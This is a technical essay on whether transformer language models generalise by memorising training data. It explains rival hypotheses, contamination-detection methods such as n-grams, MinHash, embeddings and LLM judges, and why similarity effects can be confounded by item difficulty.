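# Do pretrained transformers generalise by memorising training examples? How to test the memorisation hypothesis against similarity effects

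## The memorisation hypothesis, its rivals and what each predicts

A transformer is a type of neural network, first described in 2017, that nearly all of today's large language models use. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A mechanism called attention combines information across positions in the sequence, and the model then estimates $p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$, the probability of each possible next token $w_t$ given all the tokens before it. It answers a question by producing likely next tokens one after another.

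Before training, the network's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it computes) are random, and so is its output. Developers then train it by gradient descent. They measure how improbable the model made the real next tokens in a batch of text, calculate which small change to each parameter would have made those tokens more probable, apply the changes and repeat with the next batch. In pretraining, they do this over a very large and general body of text. They usually then train the same network for a shorter time on instructions, worked solutions and similar material. The procedure doesn't determine whether the parameters end up storing passages of text, methods for producing such text, or some of both, and these can be hard to tell apart from the model's output.

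The usual way to tell them apart is a held-out test set. A researcher divides a collection of examples at random, trains the model on one part and scores it on the other. The quantity of interest is the expected error on new examples from the same source,

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,L(f_w(x), y)\,],$$

where $f_w$ is the model with parameters $w$, $x$ is a question, $y$ its correct answer and $L$ a measure of error. Average error on the training examples tends to underestimate this, because training chose $w$ to make exactly that average small. Error on the held-out examples gives a fair estimate, because they had no influence on $w$. A lookup table that stored every training question with its answer would score perfectly on the training part and could only guess on the rest.

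A good held-out score rules out a lookup table, provided the test questions were absent from training. But a method that finds the most similar training question and adapts its answer could still score well, because a random split leaves similar questions in the training set for most test questions.

Even the proviso fails when the training data are a large part of the web. People copy published benchmarks (sets of test questions with agreed answers) into code repositories, forum threads and study guides, and web crawlers collect those pages. Many benchmark questions also resemble exercises that were online long before the benchmark existed. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, note that training collections have grown thousands of times larger since 2020, and that some runs for Meta's Llama 4 used 30 trillion tokens.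 Developers filter out test questions, mostly by searching for matching strings of characters, which misses reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues even claim that true hold-out has never been tried with these models.

### Senses of memorisation and kinds of duplicate

"Memorisation" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a good deal of disagreement comes from sliding between them.

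In verbatim recall, the simplest form of memorisation, the model reproduces an answer or a text from its training data. Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that this was more common than researchers had believed and likely to increase with model size, according to *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026). Removing repeated passages from the training data reduces verbatim recall. Gan and colleagues also describe work on "mosaic memory", in which models piece a passage together from several training texts that overlap it only in part.

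Counterfactual memorisation is how much better models do on an example when it was in their training set than when it was not. This sense of memorisation does not require a model's output to match the training text. A model that writes "2 + 2 = 4" has reproduced training text exactly, but a model trained without that line would very probably write it too, in which case the line's counterfactual memorisation is close to zero.

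Instance-based generalisation, also called case-based or exemplar-based generalisation, means answering a new item from the answers to similar stored items. The answer may be new, but the process still counts as memory because the model uses stored cases to produce it.

The memorisation hypothesis is that a model gets test items right mainly by drawing on stored training examples that match or closely resemble them. It covers both verbatim recall and instance-based generalisation. Researchers usually propose it after observing a similarity effect, which is higher accuracy on test items that resemble training examples, whatever the cause. The effect could have other explanations. Items that resemble training examples might just be easier, or might come from topics on which the model has had more chance to learn a method.

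Training examples differ in how they resemble a test item, as well as in how closely. One item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, [3]]] into [1, 2, 3]. An exact duplicate is a training document that contains the item's text word for word, apart from formatting. A near-duplicate makes small changes of wording or form, such as "Write Python code that flattens a list of lists, however deep". A semantic duplicate poses the same underlying problem in different words, so that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues found a semantic duplicate of this item in the published training data of Olmo 3. It is a piece of code whose comments describe the input as a list that may contain other lists and the output as a flat list. It shares almost no phrasing with the MBPP item, and its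 function calls itself on each inner list, whereas the benchmark's own solution works through a stack of unfinished lists.

Contamination is the presence of test items in the training data, and it is "soft" when the data contains only semantic duplicates of those items. Spiesberger and colleagues also count a training item as a semantic duplicate if it poses a more general problem that the same algorithm solves. This definition is so broad that a semantic duplicate is hard to distinguish from a good lesson. A student who worked through one and then solved the test item would get credit for having learned something. Finding a semantic duplicate in the training data therefore shows that the model could have learned from it, but not whether the model stored that example or learned a method.

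### Four explanations of a correct answer

If a model solves the list-flattening item, it may be repeating a solution that appeared with the item in its training data. Concern about this kind of verbatim recall motivated most early research on contamination, which counted exact copies of test items and measured how much they raised scores. Altered puzzles provide some evidence of such recall. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview essay, mentions tests in which researchers change the logic of a well-known brainteaser to make it much simpler, and models often respond with the pattern of the famous answer.

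Another possibility is that the item was not in the training data and the model builds an answer from the solutions to similar items. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher on automated planning, takes a similar view, describing language models as performing "universal approximate retrieval". He argues that, unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model rebuilds a completion word by word from statistical traces of its training text. It can therefore produce new combinations but cannot guarantee to reproduce anything exactly. His evidence came from planning problems such as Blocks World, which involves restacking blocks in a given order. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, solved about 30% of them. When his group replaced the names of the actions and objects with obscure ones, its performance fell sharply, although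 ordinary planning programs have no trouble with such a change.

These results come from models of 2022 and 2023, but the view they supported has a weakness that applies to newer models too. Kambhampati holds that if further training on planning problems improved a model's plans, the training would only have converted planning into retrieval from memory. On that reading, no success after training could count against his view. To be testable, the view must predict which training examples a correct answer depends on.

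Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, reach a similar view from neuroscience but judge it much more favourably. They argue that large networks and brains fit densely sampled experience directly, without extracting the rules behind it. Both then handle new cases by interpolation, using "simple, local heuristics, like nearest neighbors or averaging". To illustrate, they trained a network with about 180,600 parameters on 10,000 points from a sine curve, all with $x$ between −5 and 5, and tested it on points between −15 and 15. The network predicted new points inside the training range as well as the true formula did, but failed outside it. They then extended the training data to the whole range, replacing the curve beyond the original interval with an arbitrary random walk, and the same network fitted that too. They conclude that enough data can turn nearly every practical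 problem into one of interpolation. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, a later study, found from simulations that direct fit is a workable strategy for learning to see.

The direct-fit argument is strongest where inputs vary smoothly, as faces and curves do. In arithmetic or program code, a small change to the input can change the answer completely, and averaging neighbouring answers is then usually wrong. A network that does well on such problems by interpolating must measure similarity in a way that already reflects the problem's structure.

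A third explanation is shallow generalisation, in which training on duplicates of some items in a benchmark raises scores on its other items but not on related benchmarks. It doesn't require the model to store a copy of the item. Spiesberger and colleagues, who coined the term, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a benchmark of long stories generated from trees of logical facts. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, but stayed near 28% on another set of detective stories. The model seems to have learned how MuSR mysteries work. This is generalisation, since half the mysteries had no duplicates in the added data, but it makes the MuSR score a poor guide to how well the model reasons about mysteries in general. The lack of change on the other stories is weak evidence, because guessing would score about 24% there and the model may have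 been unable to do that test at all.

Alternatively, the model may have learned a procedure for flattening any nested list, whatever the list contains and whether or not a similar one occurred in training. Using such a procedure is rule-based generalisation. The best-known case comes from small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Nanda and colleagues (2023) and Zhong and colleagues (2023) examined the internal workings of such networks and concluded that they represent numbers as angles and add the angles. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives a general reason to expect procedures. When several solutions would reduce the training error, the model tends to learn the one that improves fastest, and a solution that applies to many examples receives more frequent and more consistent updates than one that applies to a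 single example.

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) concluded that the transformers they tested on arithmetic were case-based, because accuracy dropped when they left a block of neighbouring sums out of training. They use "case-based" to describe a pattern of behaviour and say explicitly that they do not mean a program that retrieves stored records.

### Instance-based generalisation as a formula

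The instance-based account has an exact form. Let the training data be pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and let $K(x, x_i)$ be a kernel, a function that gives a high number when $x$ and $x_i$ are similar and a low one when they are not. The prediction for a new item $x$ is then a weighted average of the stored answers:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}.$$

If $K$ is 1 for the single closest example and 0 for all others, the formula copies the nearest neighbour's answer.

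Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a language model that does this openly. They ran a trained transformer over its own training text and stored, for every position, a list of numbers $f(c_i)$ that represents the preceding context $c_i$, together with the word $v_i$ that came next. Given a new context $x$, the system finds the set $\mathcal{N}$ of the closest stored contexts and lets them vote:

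$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} \mathbb{1}[y = v_i]\; e^{-d(f(c_i),\, f(x))}.$$

Here $d$ is the squared distance between two representations, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[y = v_i]$ is 1 when the stored word is $y$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the context is "Australia's seat of government is" and the search returns three neighbours. One, with $d = 0.5$, continued with "Canberra". The other two, with $d = 1$ and $d = 2$, continued with "Sydney". The weights are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.14, so "Canberra" gets 55% of the vote. Without the "Canberra" example, "Sydney" would get all of it. This dependence on particular neighbours distinguishes an instance-based predictor, and a test should check for it.

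The final model mixes this vote with the transformer's own prediction. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the mixture reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts, from 18.65 to 16.12 without any further training. A transformer trained on 100 million tokens, with 3 billion more available for lookup, reached 13.73, against 15.17 for one trained on all 3 billion. Lookup helped most with rare patterns such as names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. Matching on surface strings of words gave almost no gain, so much of the improvement came from the learned measure of similarity. The experiment shows that predicting from neighbours works well for language, but it is not evidence that an ordinary transformer does this internally. If anything, the gain suggests that the plain transformer was not making full use of its neighbours.

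Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, made the stronger claim that ordinary networks are already predictors of this type. The derivation is short. A training step on example $x_i$ changes the parameters, and this changes the prediction for every other input $x$ too, in proportion to how well the gradients of the two predictions line up. With very small steps, the prediction $y(x)$ changes during training at the rate

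$$\frac{dy(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\; \nabla_w y(x) \cdot \nabla_w y(x_i).$$

Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

$$y(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b,$$

where $K(x, x_i)$ is the accumulated alignment of the gradients, $b$ is the untrained model's prediction and $a_i$ reflects how much example $i$ still had to teach along the way. Domingos concluded that deep networks in effect memorise their data and match new queries against it.

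The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show whether a model relies on stored cases or a learned rule. Take a straight line $y = wx$ fitted by gradient descent. Its kernel is the product $x \cdot x_i$, up to a constant, so the theorem gives $y = \left(w_0 + \sum_i a_i x_i\right) x$. This can be read either as a weighted sum over stored examples or as the rule "multiply by $w$", which works for any $x$ however far from the data. The theorem covers every model trained by gradient descent with small steps, including one that has found exactly the right rule. Examples with similar gradients also need not look similar to a reader. Domingos himself points out that all the peaks of a sine wave are close together in gradient space, however far apart they lie on the axis.

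Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) add in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that the weights $a_i$ depend on the query $x$, unlike those of a normal kernel machine, so they are hard to interpret as the importance of stored examples. They still agree with part of his conclusion because of their experiments, in which networks interpolated perfectly on simple problems but failed on samples far from the training data when the problem was hard, such as recovering a shape from its boundary.

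### What the random-label experiments showed

Much of the modern debate started with one set of experiments on image classifiers. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took standard collections of labelled photographs, replaced every label with a random one and trained standard networks on the result. Because the random labels have no relation to the pictures, a network has nothing general to learn and can only get the training labels right by storing them.

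The networks fitted random labels easily. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, an Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters fitted 100% of the random training labels and scored 9.78% on test images, about chance. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it again fitted 100% of the training set but scored 85.75% on test images. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in a thousand classes, the network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. The researchers had not retuned anything, and training took only slightly longer than with true labels. Networks could also fit labels attached to pure noise.

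This overturned a common explanation of generalisation, that networks lack the capacity to memorise. It leaves open whether they memorise when the data have structure. On CIFAR-10, the same architecture and training method scored at chance on test images after training on random labels and far above chance after training on true ones, which suggests that networks do more than memorise when the data have structure. Hasson and colleagues attribute the difference to the world that the data come from. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted the false labels and still picked up the signal in the rest, though test error rose steadily as the noise increased.

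*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) examined whether networks treat real data in the same way, using k-nearest neighbours as its model of a memorising algorithm. According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), the 2017 paper found that networks often learn simpler structure before they fit noise. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, networks that had memorised identical random labels agreed on the training images but differed substantially on new ones, so memorised answers alone do little to determine how a network behaves on other inputs.

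The amount of training data also matters. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, trained image generators on sets of increasing size. As the sets grew, copies of training images became rarer and new images more common. Larger networks needed more training data before this shift occurred. Image generators differ from language models in many ways, but the pattern suggests that results from small training sets may not hold for large ones.

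### Why the line between cases and rules is not sharp

Column addition follows a clear rule, but it still requires memory. To add 42 and 57, one has to know that 2 + 7 is 9 and that 4 + 5 is 9. Hu and colleagues, who give this example, call such memorised facts "unit rules". There are 100 sums of two single digits, compared with 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100 and ten billion pairs below 100,000. Memorising the 100 sums and the method of carrying is enough to add any of these pairs, whereas memorising whole cases requires a new entry for each pair.

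Hu and colleagues call reasoning rule-based if the set of unit rules is finite and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover it. This criterion works for addition in general but less well for a limited task. If a test only includes sums of numbers below 100, the complete table of 10,000 answers is also finite, and a web crawl may well contain it. The size that counts as reasonable has also changed by several orders of magnitude. Their other criterion, how accuracy changes when particular cases are missing from training, works better.

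A model can also use both memorised examples and a general procedure. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes "benign overfitting", in which a model learns the general pattern, memorises oddities, and applies the pattern to anything not too close to a memorised example. Memorising exceptions can even protect the general pattern, since a model that stores penguins as an exception need not weaken its rule that birds fly. The memorisation hypothesis is therefore best read as a claim about how much of a model's performance comes from memorisation, as the word "mainly" implies. That proportion may differ between benchmarks and between items of one benchmark.

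### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the training data and retrains the model, or changes the question. The first three interventions in the table are cumulative. The researcher removes exact copies, then near neighbours as well, then every similar case in a whole region, such as all sums with both numbers between 40 and 60. In the last column, the researcher changes the question so that it looks much the same but has a different correct answer.

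| Explanation | Remove exact copies | Also remove near neighbours | Remove a whole region of similar cases | Add duplicates of some test items | Alter the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | Accuracy on those items falls to the level of unseen items | No further fall | No further fall | Exact copies help the copied items only | Model gives the old answer |
| Instance-based generalisation | Small fall, since neighbours remain | Marked fall | Failure, worst in the middle of the gap | Gains on copied items and on any others close to them | Answer moves towards that of the closest stored case |
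| Shallow generalisation | Little change while other problems of the benchmark's type remain | Little change, on the same condition | Fall if the region includes the benchmark's whole type of problem | Gains on copied and uncopied items; control benchmark flat | Accuracy holds if the benchmark's format and usual structure survive |
| Learned procedure | No change | No change | No change while the remaining data cover the basic steps | Little gain if the model already had the procedure; otherwise gains reach the control benchmark too | Correct new answer, if the new question is no harder |

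A control benchmark is a related test for which nobody added duplicates to the training data or removed them from it. Without one, we cannot use the column on added duplicates to tell shallow generalisation from a newly learned procedure.

No single column is enough to decide between the hypotheses. If removing exact copies changes nothing, that rules out verbatim recall but leaves the other three. Removing a whole region is the best way to distinguish reliance on instances from reliance on procedures, but it can easily remove something a procedure needs, such as every example of a particular digit, in which case a fall in accuracy proves little. Altered questions have a similar problem. A model that retrieves fails on Kambhampati's renamed Blocks World problems, but they would also be harder for a model that follows a procedure and uses the ordinary meanings of "stack" and "block" to keep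 track of its place in it.

Real results may also fit more than one row. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MBPP, accuracy rose by 16.6 percentage points on the copied items and by only 2.4 on the others, much as verbatim recall predicts. Training on semantic duplicates of the same items looks more like learning to program, because it raised accuracy on the other half by 7.2 points and on the control benchmark, another set of Python exercises, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

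The size of a change matters as much as its direction. Suppose guessing scores 25% on a test and the model scores 80%. If removing every exact and near match from the training data lowers accuracy to 78%, stored examples accounted for 2 of the 55 points above chance, and the memorisation hypothesis is false for that test, even though some memorisation took place. If accuracy instead drops to 35%, stored examples accounted for 45 of those points. Someone without access to the training data can check only the last column of the table. The other columns require at least a copy of the data and a way to find the examples that resemble a given test item.

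## Finding the training examples closest to a test item

Testing the memorisation hypothesis starts with finding the training examples that a model could have drawn on. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that inspect the training data from methods that only query the model, for example by asking it to reproduce test questions. Querying works on closed models but mostly detects verbatim recall. A model that trained on a reworded question may answer the original correctly without being able to recite it, so researchers need the training data to find semantic duplicates.

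The test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and the training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The answer to both is 81. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found 79 such reworded test questions in the MATH training set.

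### Runs of words

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. To search with n-grams, a developer lists every run of, say, 13 words in a benchmark and looks for each one in the training text. The method is fast, and long runs rarely match by accident. OpenAI counted a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. The two MATH questions have only nine words each, so a search for 13-word runs cannot match them. Shorter runs wouldn't help, because the longest run the two questions share is "How many", which also occurs in many unrelated questions.

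The developers of Olmo 3, at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote their own n-gram tool, which they describe in the model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). The tool samples n-grams from a training document at regular intervals and looks them up in a list of n-grams from the benchmarks. When one matches, the tool counts how many neighbouring n-grams on both sides also match, and removes the document if the count passes a threshold. The developers found entire validation and test sets this way, many of them pasted into templates in older collections of instructions. They needed several attempts to get the tool right. The first version failed on one reading-comprehension benchmark because of a preprocessing fault, and on another because its short questions refer to long passages.

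N-gram searches also produce false matches. Yang and colleagues give the example of two group theory questions with identical answer options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on). The shared options are enough for an n-gram match, although the questions concern different statements.

### MinHash

MinHash estimates how much two whole documents overlap, which suits near-copies such as a web page that someone reposted with small edits. It treats each document as the set of its short word runs. For two such sets $A$ and $B$, the overlap is the Jaccard similarity,

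$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of runs that occur in both documents divided by the number that occur in either. With two-word runs, each MATH question has eight. They share one, so $J = 1/15$, or about 0.07.

Computing $J$ for every pair among millions of documents would take far too long, so MinHash gives each document a short signature. A hash function $h$ assigns every word run a number that is effectively random, and the signature keeps only the smallest number in the document. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to belong to any run in $A \cup B$, and the two signatures agree exactly when that run is in both sets. Hence

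$$P\left[\min h(A) = \min h(B)\right] = J(A,B).$$

With 100 hash functions, the share of signatures on which two documents agree is a good estimate of $J$. To avoid comparing every pair, a developer can divide the 100 signatures into 20 groups of five and compare only pairs that agree on all five signatures in at least one group. A pair is then compared with probability $1-(1-J^5)^{20}$, which is 99.96% at $J = 0.8$, 0.6% at $J = 0.2$ and about 3 in 100,000 for the MATH questions.

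MinHash therefore misses rewording almost entirely. It also misses short items inside long documents. If a question contains 50 runs of words and the page it appears on contains 2,000, the similarity is at most 0.025, even for a perfect copy. The same happens with code, where a test item is usually one function and a training document is a file with many. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) therefore compares each solution with stretches of a file rather than the whole file. It uses Levenshtein similarity, which depends on how many characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. This takes more computation and still isn't enough, since two programs that do the same thing can differ in every variable name, so the paper also measures semantic similarity.

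### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A researcher embeds every training text once, embeds the test item, and ranks the training texts by cosine similarity. "Multiples of 11" and "divisible by 11" now count as close, although they have only a number in common.

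This method can match texts merely because they share a topic or format, so no single similarity threshold works for every subject. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a threshold of 0.8 suited questions on abstract algebra but missed reworded questions on sociology. Lowering it to 0.4 would have flagged many unrelated algebra questions, because algebra questions resemble one another.

Some duplicates also look quite different. One MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Spiesberger and colleagues matched it to a training example that asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second. A similarity score can flag such a pair, but it cannot show that a solution to one solves the other.

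### A judge for the close matches

Deciding whether a training text is a rewording of a test item requires reading both. People are the most reliable judges, but a large search produces hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many for people to read. Yang and colleagues used embeddings to find the $k$ closest training texts for each test item, then asked GPT-4 whether any of them was a rewording. They found the MATH pair this way.

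A judge needs a rule for what counts as a match, and the rule can change the result considerably. In one training problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, when Diane turns 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. In a test problem, when Emil turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. Both ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages. Yang and colleagues left open whether such a pair should count as contamination. Under the memorisation hypothesis, the pair is a natural candidate for instance-based generalisation, although the training problem is also an ordinary practice problem.

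Their main contribution was to show how poorly the older filters detect reworded questions. They took 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs from each of three subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and scored each method by F1. F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates with the share of real duplicates that are flagged, and is 0 if the method finds none. A 10-gram search scored 0 on reworded questions in all three subjects. One embedding model scored between 0.81 and 0.99 on them, but at most 0.18 when the rewording was a translation into Chinese. Embeddings followed by a judge scored at least 0.94 in every test.

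Reworded items could also raise scores a lot. Meta's Llama 2 13B went from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU after training on reworded versions of the test, which put it level with GPT-4, then the leading model. It had gone through the reworded test 16 times, far more exposure than a web crawl would give. When the researchers searched samples of three real training sets, they found reworded versions of 8.5% to 18.9% of the items in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises.

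### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues used a similar pipeline on far more data. They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data, which consists of worked answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. They also embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining data that preserved the proportion of each source type. They compared each test item with about 350 million texts, or roughly 250 gigabytes.

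They first ranked these texts by cosine similarity to each test item and kept either the 100 closest or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each match was a semantic duplicate and labelled how it related to the test item, for example as the same task in other words or as a harder task whose solution covers the test item. The researchers used over 13,000 of these labels per benchmark to train smaller, cheaper classifiers.

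All 257 MBPP items they checked had at least one semantic duplicate. So did just over three quarters of 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and harder problems were about as likely to have one as easier ones. For the MuSR mysteries, the closest matches had a similarity of only about 0.40, and none were duplicates. A high similarity made a duplicate likely but not certain. Under 1% of matches below 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of those above 0.8.

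At least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, were in the reinforcement-learning data word for word, with solutions. Among puzzles with grids of 4 × 4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. An ordinary string search should catch these copies. The developers describe an n-gram filter for midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, but it didn't cover the reinforcement-learning data.

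### How far to trust the judge

Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against human labels. For MBPP, they used 20 pairs in nearly every category and had the judge label each pair ten times. It marked 96.5% of reworded tasks as duplicates, along with 83.5% of training tasks that were broader than the test item and 4.5% of unrelated pairs. On CodeForces, with 23 pairs per category, it marked no unrelated pairs as duplicates but missed 30.4% of the broader tasks. The smaller classifiers missed 11% of duplicates for MBPP and 16% for CodeForces, and about 97% of the pairs they flagged were duplicates according to the labels. The 97% figure would be lower in a real search, where duplicates usually make up less than the quarter of pairs they did in this check.

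The researchers conclude that the judge's errors make their estimates too low. This is plausible for the total number of duplicates, but less so for the share of items with at least one. If the judge wrongly accepts 4.5% of unrelated pairs, an MBPP item with no duplicates would still be assigned four or five among its 100 closest matches. The 100% figure for MBPP is therefore weak evidence by itself. Counting only the closest match gives a better figure, because the judge has just one chance per item to accept a false duplicate. By that measure, 90% of MBPP items still had a duplicate.

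The definition of a duplicate was broad at first and became broader. Under the final instructions, the judge was to count a training problem as a duplicate if it gave "significant algorithmic insight" into a major part of the test problem.

### Search depth and the estimate of 4 in 10,000

Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, but more than three quarters had one among their 100 closest matches. One reason is that an embedding reflects a problem's story as well as its algorithm, so an unrelated problem about a similar game can rank above a true duplicate with a different story. Each additional match also gives the judge another chance to mistake a non-duplicate for a duplicate, so some of the increase may be spurious.

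Searching more data has a similar effect. Suppose an item has 100 duplicates in the full pretraining data. A random 1% sample would contain none of them with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, and would miss a single copy 99% of the time. An item with no match in the sample may therefore still have duplicates in the full data, so the sample that Spiesberger and colleagues searched is not enough to support their conclusion that Olmo 3's data contain no duplicates of MuSR.

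They also estimated how common duplicates are. For each MBPP item, they drew 100 random texts from the closest 0.1% of the training data, and on average the judge accepted 40 of them. If the remaining 99.9% contains no duplicates, the rate is

$$0.001 \times 0.40 = 0.0004,$$

or 4 in 10,000 training examples for each test item. They later used this rate to set the dose in a finetuning experiment. Applied to all 350 million texts, however, it implies about 140,000 duplicates of every MBPP item, whereas the paper's appendix puts the number at tens to one hundred across the whole dataset. The lower number may count only matches that the judge examined. Until someone resolves this, the estimate is best treated as a rough figure for simple programming exercises. CodeForces problems had only a few duplicates each.

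### What standard decontamination leaves behind

Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the filters that developers disclosed for nine model releases, and nearly all of the filters match strings. DeepSeek-R1's filter used 10-grams, GPT-3's used 13-grams, and Claude Opus 4.5's used 20-grams. Google mentions a semantic method for Gemini 2.5 but gives no details. None of the nine reports mentions MinHash for this filtering.

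Such filters can remove few of the duplicates that the search found. The researchers sorted 2,350 of these duplicates by form. Near-verbatim copies of the test item made up only 2.2% for MBPP and 15.3% for CodeForces, and even these, by the researchers' definition, differed enough to escape standard deduplication. Paraphrases in the same language made up 19.3% and 9.9%. The largest group, 42.9% for MBPP and 63.2% for CodeForces, had a different problem statement and shared only the algorithm. A filter that removed this group would also remove much of the material from which a model could learn to program.

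### Opportunity and use

A match establishes at most that a model had the opportunity to memorise something useful. The judge's instructions for MBPP were to compare the tasks and ignore any solutions, so a duplicate can come with a wrong answer. In one of the CodeForces duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues print, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and the program has to output how many Alice eats. The training example includes a Python solution that outputs 0 when there is only one cake, although Alice moves first and eats it, so a model that reproduced this solution would fail the test item.

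A rise in score after training on copies also does not show that the copies caused it. Olmo 3 scored 18% on ZebraLogic after training on worked answers, 28.4% after training on pairs of answers and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the last rise to the copied puzzles, which is reasonable, but reinforcement learning also gave the model practice on many other problems. The score rose more during training on pairs of answers, where they found no duplicates of ZebraLogic.

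The developers of Olmo 3 tested the effect of copies more directly by running midtraining with and without the documents their filter had flagged. *Olmo 3* reports that scores on some benchmarks, including DROP, fell substantially without these documents. The filter had removed over 60,000 examples from DROP's own training set along with any test items, so the model may have lost useful training data as well as answers to memorise. All of GSM8K was in the data, yet the model scored higher on it when trained without the copies. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the test.

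## Why higher accuracy on familiar items does not show memorisation

The simplest test of the memorisation hypothesis is to rank test items by their similarity to the nearest training example and check whether the model is more accurate on those near the top. Models usually are. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan ranked the MBPP exercises by how closely their solutions resembled programs in the training data of StarCoderBase-15.5B, a 2023 code model. The model solved 72% of the exercises in the top tenth and 22% of those in the bottom tenth. Image classifiers also tend to be more accurate on items that closely resemble their training data.

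Memorisation would explain why a model is more accurate on items that closely match its training data. So would any confounder, meaning a factor that makes an item both easier to answer and more likely to have a close match. Difficulty is the obvious candidate, because tutorials and textbooks repeat standard exercises far more often than unusual ones. Another is how much the model trained on the item's topic.

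### A 30-point gap with no memorisation

A hypothetical benchmark has 500 easy items and 500 hard ones. The training data contains near-duplicates of 80% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones. The model solves 90% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones, whether or not they have a near-duplicate.

| | With a near-duplicate | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 360 of 400 correct (90%) | 90 of 100 correct (90%) |
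| Hard items | 40 of 100 correct (40%) | 160 of 400 correct (40%) |
| All items | 400 of 500 correct (80%) | 250 of 500 correct (50%) |

A researcher who looks only at the bottom row finds a gap of 30 points, although by construction the duplicates made no difference to any answer. The gap arises because 80% of the items with duplicates are easy, compared with 20% of the items without. When duplicates have no effect, the gap is

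$$\left[P(\text{easy} \mid \text{duplicate}) - P(\text{easy} \mid \text{no duplicate})\right] \times (A_{\text{easy}} - A_{\text{hard}}) = (0.8 - 0.2) \times (0.9 - 0.4) = 0.30,$$

where $A$ is the model's accuracy on each kind of item. It disappears only if duplicates are equally common among easy and hard items, or if the model finds both equally easy.

Scores on a "clean" subset have the same problem. Dropping every item with a duplicate would lower the invented model's score from 65% to 50%, which looks as if contamination had inflated the score by 15 points. When Riddell and colleagues removed all MBPP exercises with a match above 80 on their 100-point similarity scale, StarCoderBase-15.5B's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 29.7%. The fall alone doesn't show how much the matches had helped.

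Real benchmarks can have the same imbalance. Spiesberger and colleagues report that easier CodeForces problems were more likely than harder ones to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. This corrects the earlier statement that the two groups were about equally likely to have one.

### Comparing items of equal difficulty

Researchers can correct for this by comparing items with and without duplicates at the same level of difficulty. In stratification, they split the items into groups of similar difficulty, take the difference in accuracy within each group, and average the differences, weighted by group size. In the invented case, the differences are 90 − 90 among easy items and 40 − 40 among hard ones, so the adjusted gap is zero.

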